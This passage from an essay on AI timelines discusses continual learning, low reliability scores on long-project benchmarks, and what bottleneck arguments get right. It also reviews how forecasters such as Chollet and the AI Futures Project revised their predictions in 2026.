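Continual learning means keeping what one learns on the job. The connections in a language model don't normally change while it works, so it starts each conversation from the same state unless the harness carries something over. Carrying things over helps a great deal. In one advanced setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and save its own code while it played the games. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. People don't learn this way, but the saved code serves some of the same purposes. It's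 less clear whether it can replace months of experience in a workplace, because each game is short and the rules stay the same.

Whether models can learn from little data depends on what counts as data. ARC Prize expected that models would need more actions than people to learn a game, and this bottleneck prediction failed in about half a year. But Astra had already been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and a person learns to talk, cook and drive from far less. A skeptic can say that models' quick learning depends on slow learning beforehand. This matters for a forecast mainly where there is little to train on, and Epoch's charts may be such a case.

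Reliability has the most evidence behind it, and the numbers look dismal:

- In long office projects built from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, as The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports.
- On the hardest tier of a Berkeley test covering 55 occupations, every agent scored 0%, according to The College Fix.
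- On the Remote Labor Index the best score was 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the test came out, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Claude Fable 5 took all three tests and scored highest on the first and third. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, so these figures are somewhat dated.

All-or-nothing scores like these are also easy to extrapolate badly. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 20 in 12% of projects (0.9²⁰). At 95% per requirement the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. A model could therefore improve steadily for years while completing almost no projects, and then its score could rise suddenly. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, so the rise may be smaller or may stall. Even so, a score of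 3% is weak evidence that high scores are far off.

ARC Prize itself points to goals that nobody has spelled out as the obstacle, since its games, unlike the world, have a definite end. Epoch's results support this. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn one into a runnable experiment. An estimate from inside Anthropic is evidence against this view. In the fall of 2026, the evaluation group METR judged that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. AI research is open-ended work, but people still choose most of its direction, and a tool can double the speed of a project without being able to set its goals.

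These proposals follow the same reasoning as the old argument about analogy, that general AI needs an ability machines lack and is therefore far away. The claim of necessity is stronger this time. Hofstadter needed a theory of the mind to show that thinking requires analogy, but it takes no theory to see that an employee who can't be relied on to finish a project isn't doing the job. The argument about continual learning is closer to the one about analogy, because saved notes may turn out to be an adequate substitute, much as fast search was in chess.

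The claim that progress is slow is weaker than it was in 2012, when Mitchell could point to twenty years with little movement. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sixfold since its release. Memory scored zero on the 2025 checklist, but a change of harness could then largely supply it, at least in games. Anyone who infers from today's obstacles that general AI is decades away needs a reason to expect progress to slow, other than the fact that models still can't do certain things.

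### Who changed their forecasts

Chollet doubted current methods but did not predict a long wait. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the summary of a talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict data, had "plateaued on true generalization". According to a forum user who replied to intenex, he wrote in February 2026 that he expected models to saturate the ARC-AGI-3 test in "about one year", and that scores would climb fast if the big laboratories aimed at it. When Astra arrived, another user quoted him in kibae's thread as saying that progress had come about twice as fast as he anticipated, so his forecast was off by about six months.

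The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, regularly revises its forecasts, which concern automated AI research more than human-like thought. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also acknowledged a large weakness in their earlier method, which extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete, because nobody knew what length, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

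The big change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a stricter standard than either definition of general AI given at the start, so if the forecast is right, AI should meet those definitions even sooner.

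Their main reason was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then extended the trend with several methods. Most of the simple ones gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match the speedup, gave February 2027.

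The new forecasts extrapolate from a short and unusual stretch of progress, just as Hanson got his estimate of a century by extrapolating from a long and quiet one. They also rely heavily on one evaluator's estimate that one company's pace was double the historical rate, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Lifland and colleagues say that they wrote quickly and could not confidently work out why their model had been wrong. Unlike Hanson, they can argue that the pace will keep rising because AI now contributes to its own improvement. But a shortage of computing power or good ideas could slow that feedback loop, and a forecast for next year leaves little room for delay.

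Other observers moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimated the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought many people were reacting to evidence they should have noticed months before. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

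Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took between six and 18. Todd had also underestimated progress in a March 2025 article that many readers had dismissed as hype. The comparison covers only a short period, in which progress happened to be fast. A similar review of Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction would have found it too optimistic.

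### What bottleneck reasoning gets right

People who argue that a bottleneck is holding AI back have often been right about what was missing, and so about what engineers should work on. Chollet said that a model which only retrieves stored patterns would not solve new puzzles, and scores stayed near zero until developers trained models to reason at length. Hendrycks and colleagues named memory as a bottleneck in 2025, and poor memory was later found to explain part of the low early scores on the games.

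The same reasoning applies to jobs, because most jobs fail at their weakest step. One bad setting made Astra's pilot experiment worthless, however good the rest may have been. A forecaster who averages a model's abilities will expect it to be useful sooner than one who looks at what it does worst. The gap between benchmark scores and Epoch's verdicts suggests that a model's weakest ability is the better basis for forecasts about employment.

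The reasoning doesn't show how long the missing ability will take to develop. A diagnosis that something is missing is as consistent with a wait of six months as with a wait of a century. Skeptics who inferred the length of the wait from the diagnosis were relying on the past pace of research, whether they said so or not. Publishing the diagnosis can even shorten the wait. Chollet turned his into a series of tests with prizes, and he expected laboratories to aim at them. The first test went unbeaten for about five years, the second for about sixteen months at most, and the third for about six months.

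That sequence may be a poor guide to the next obstacle, because a computer can mark answers to those tests instantly, so a developer can let a model practice on millions of variations. Many jobs lack such a check. Judging whether a chart is clear takes a designer, and it may take a year to find out whether a research plan was good. The failed forecasts about radiologists and self-driving cars concerned work that is also slow to assess, where mistakes are serious and the real test is performance in the world. If any of today's obstacles lasts a long time, it will probably be one where work is hard to score. However, human judges grade the Remote Labor Index by hand, and scores on it have still climbed quickly.
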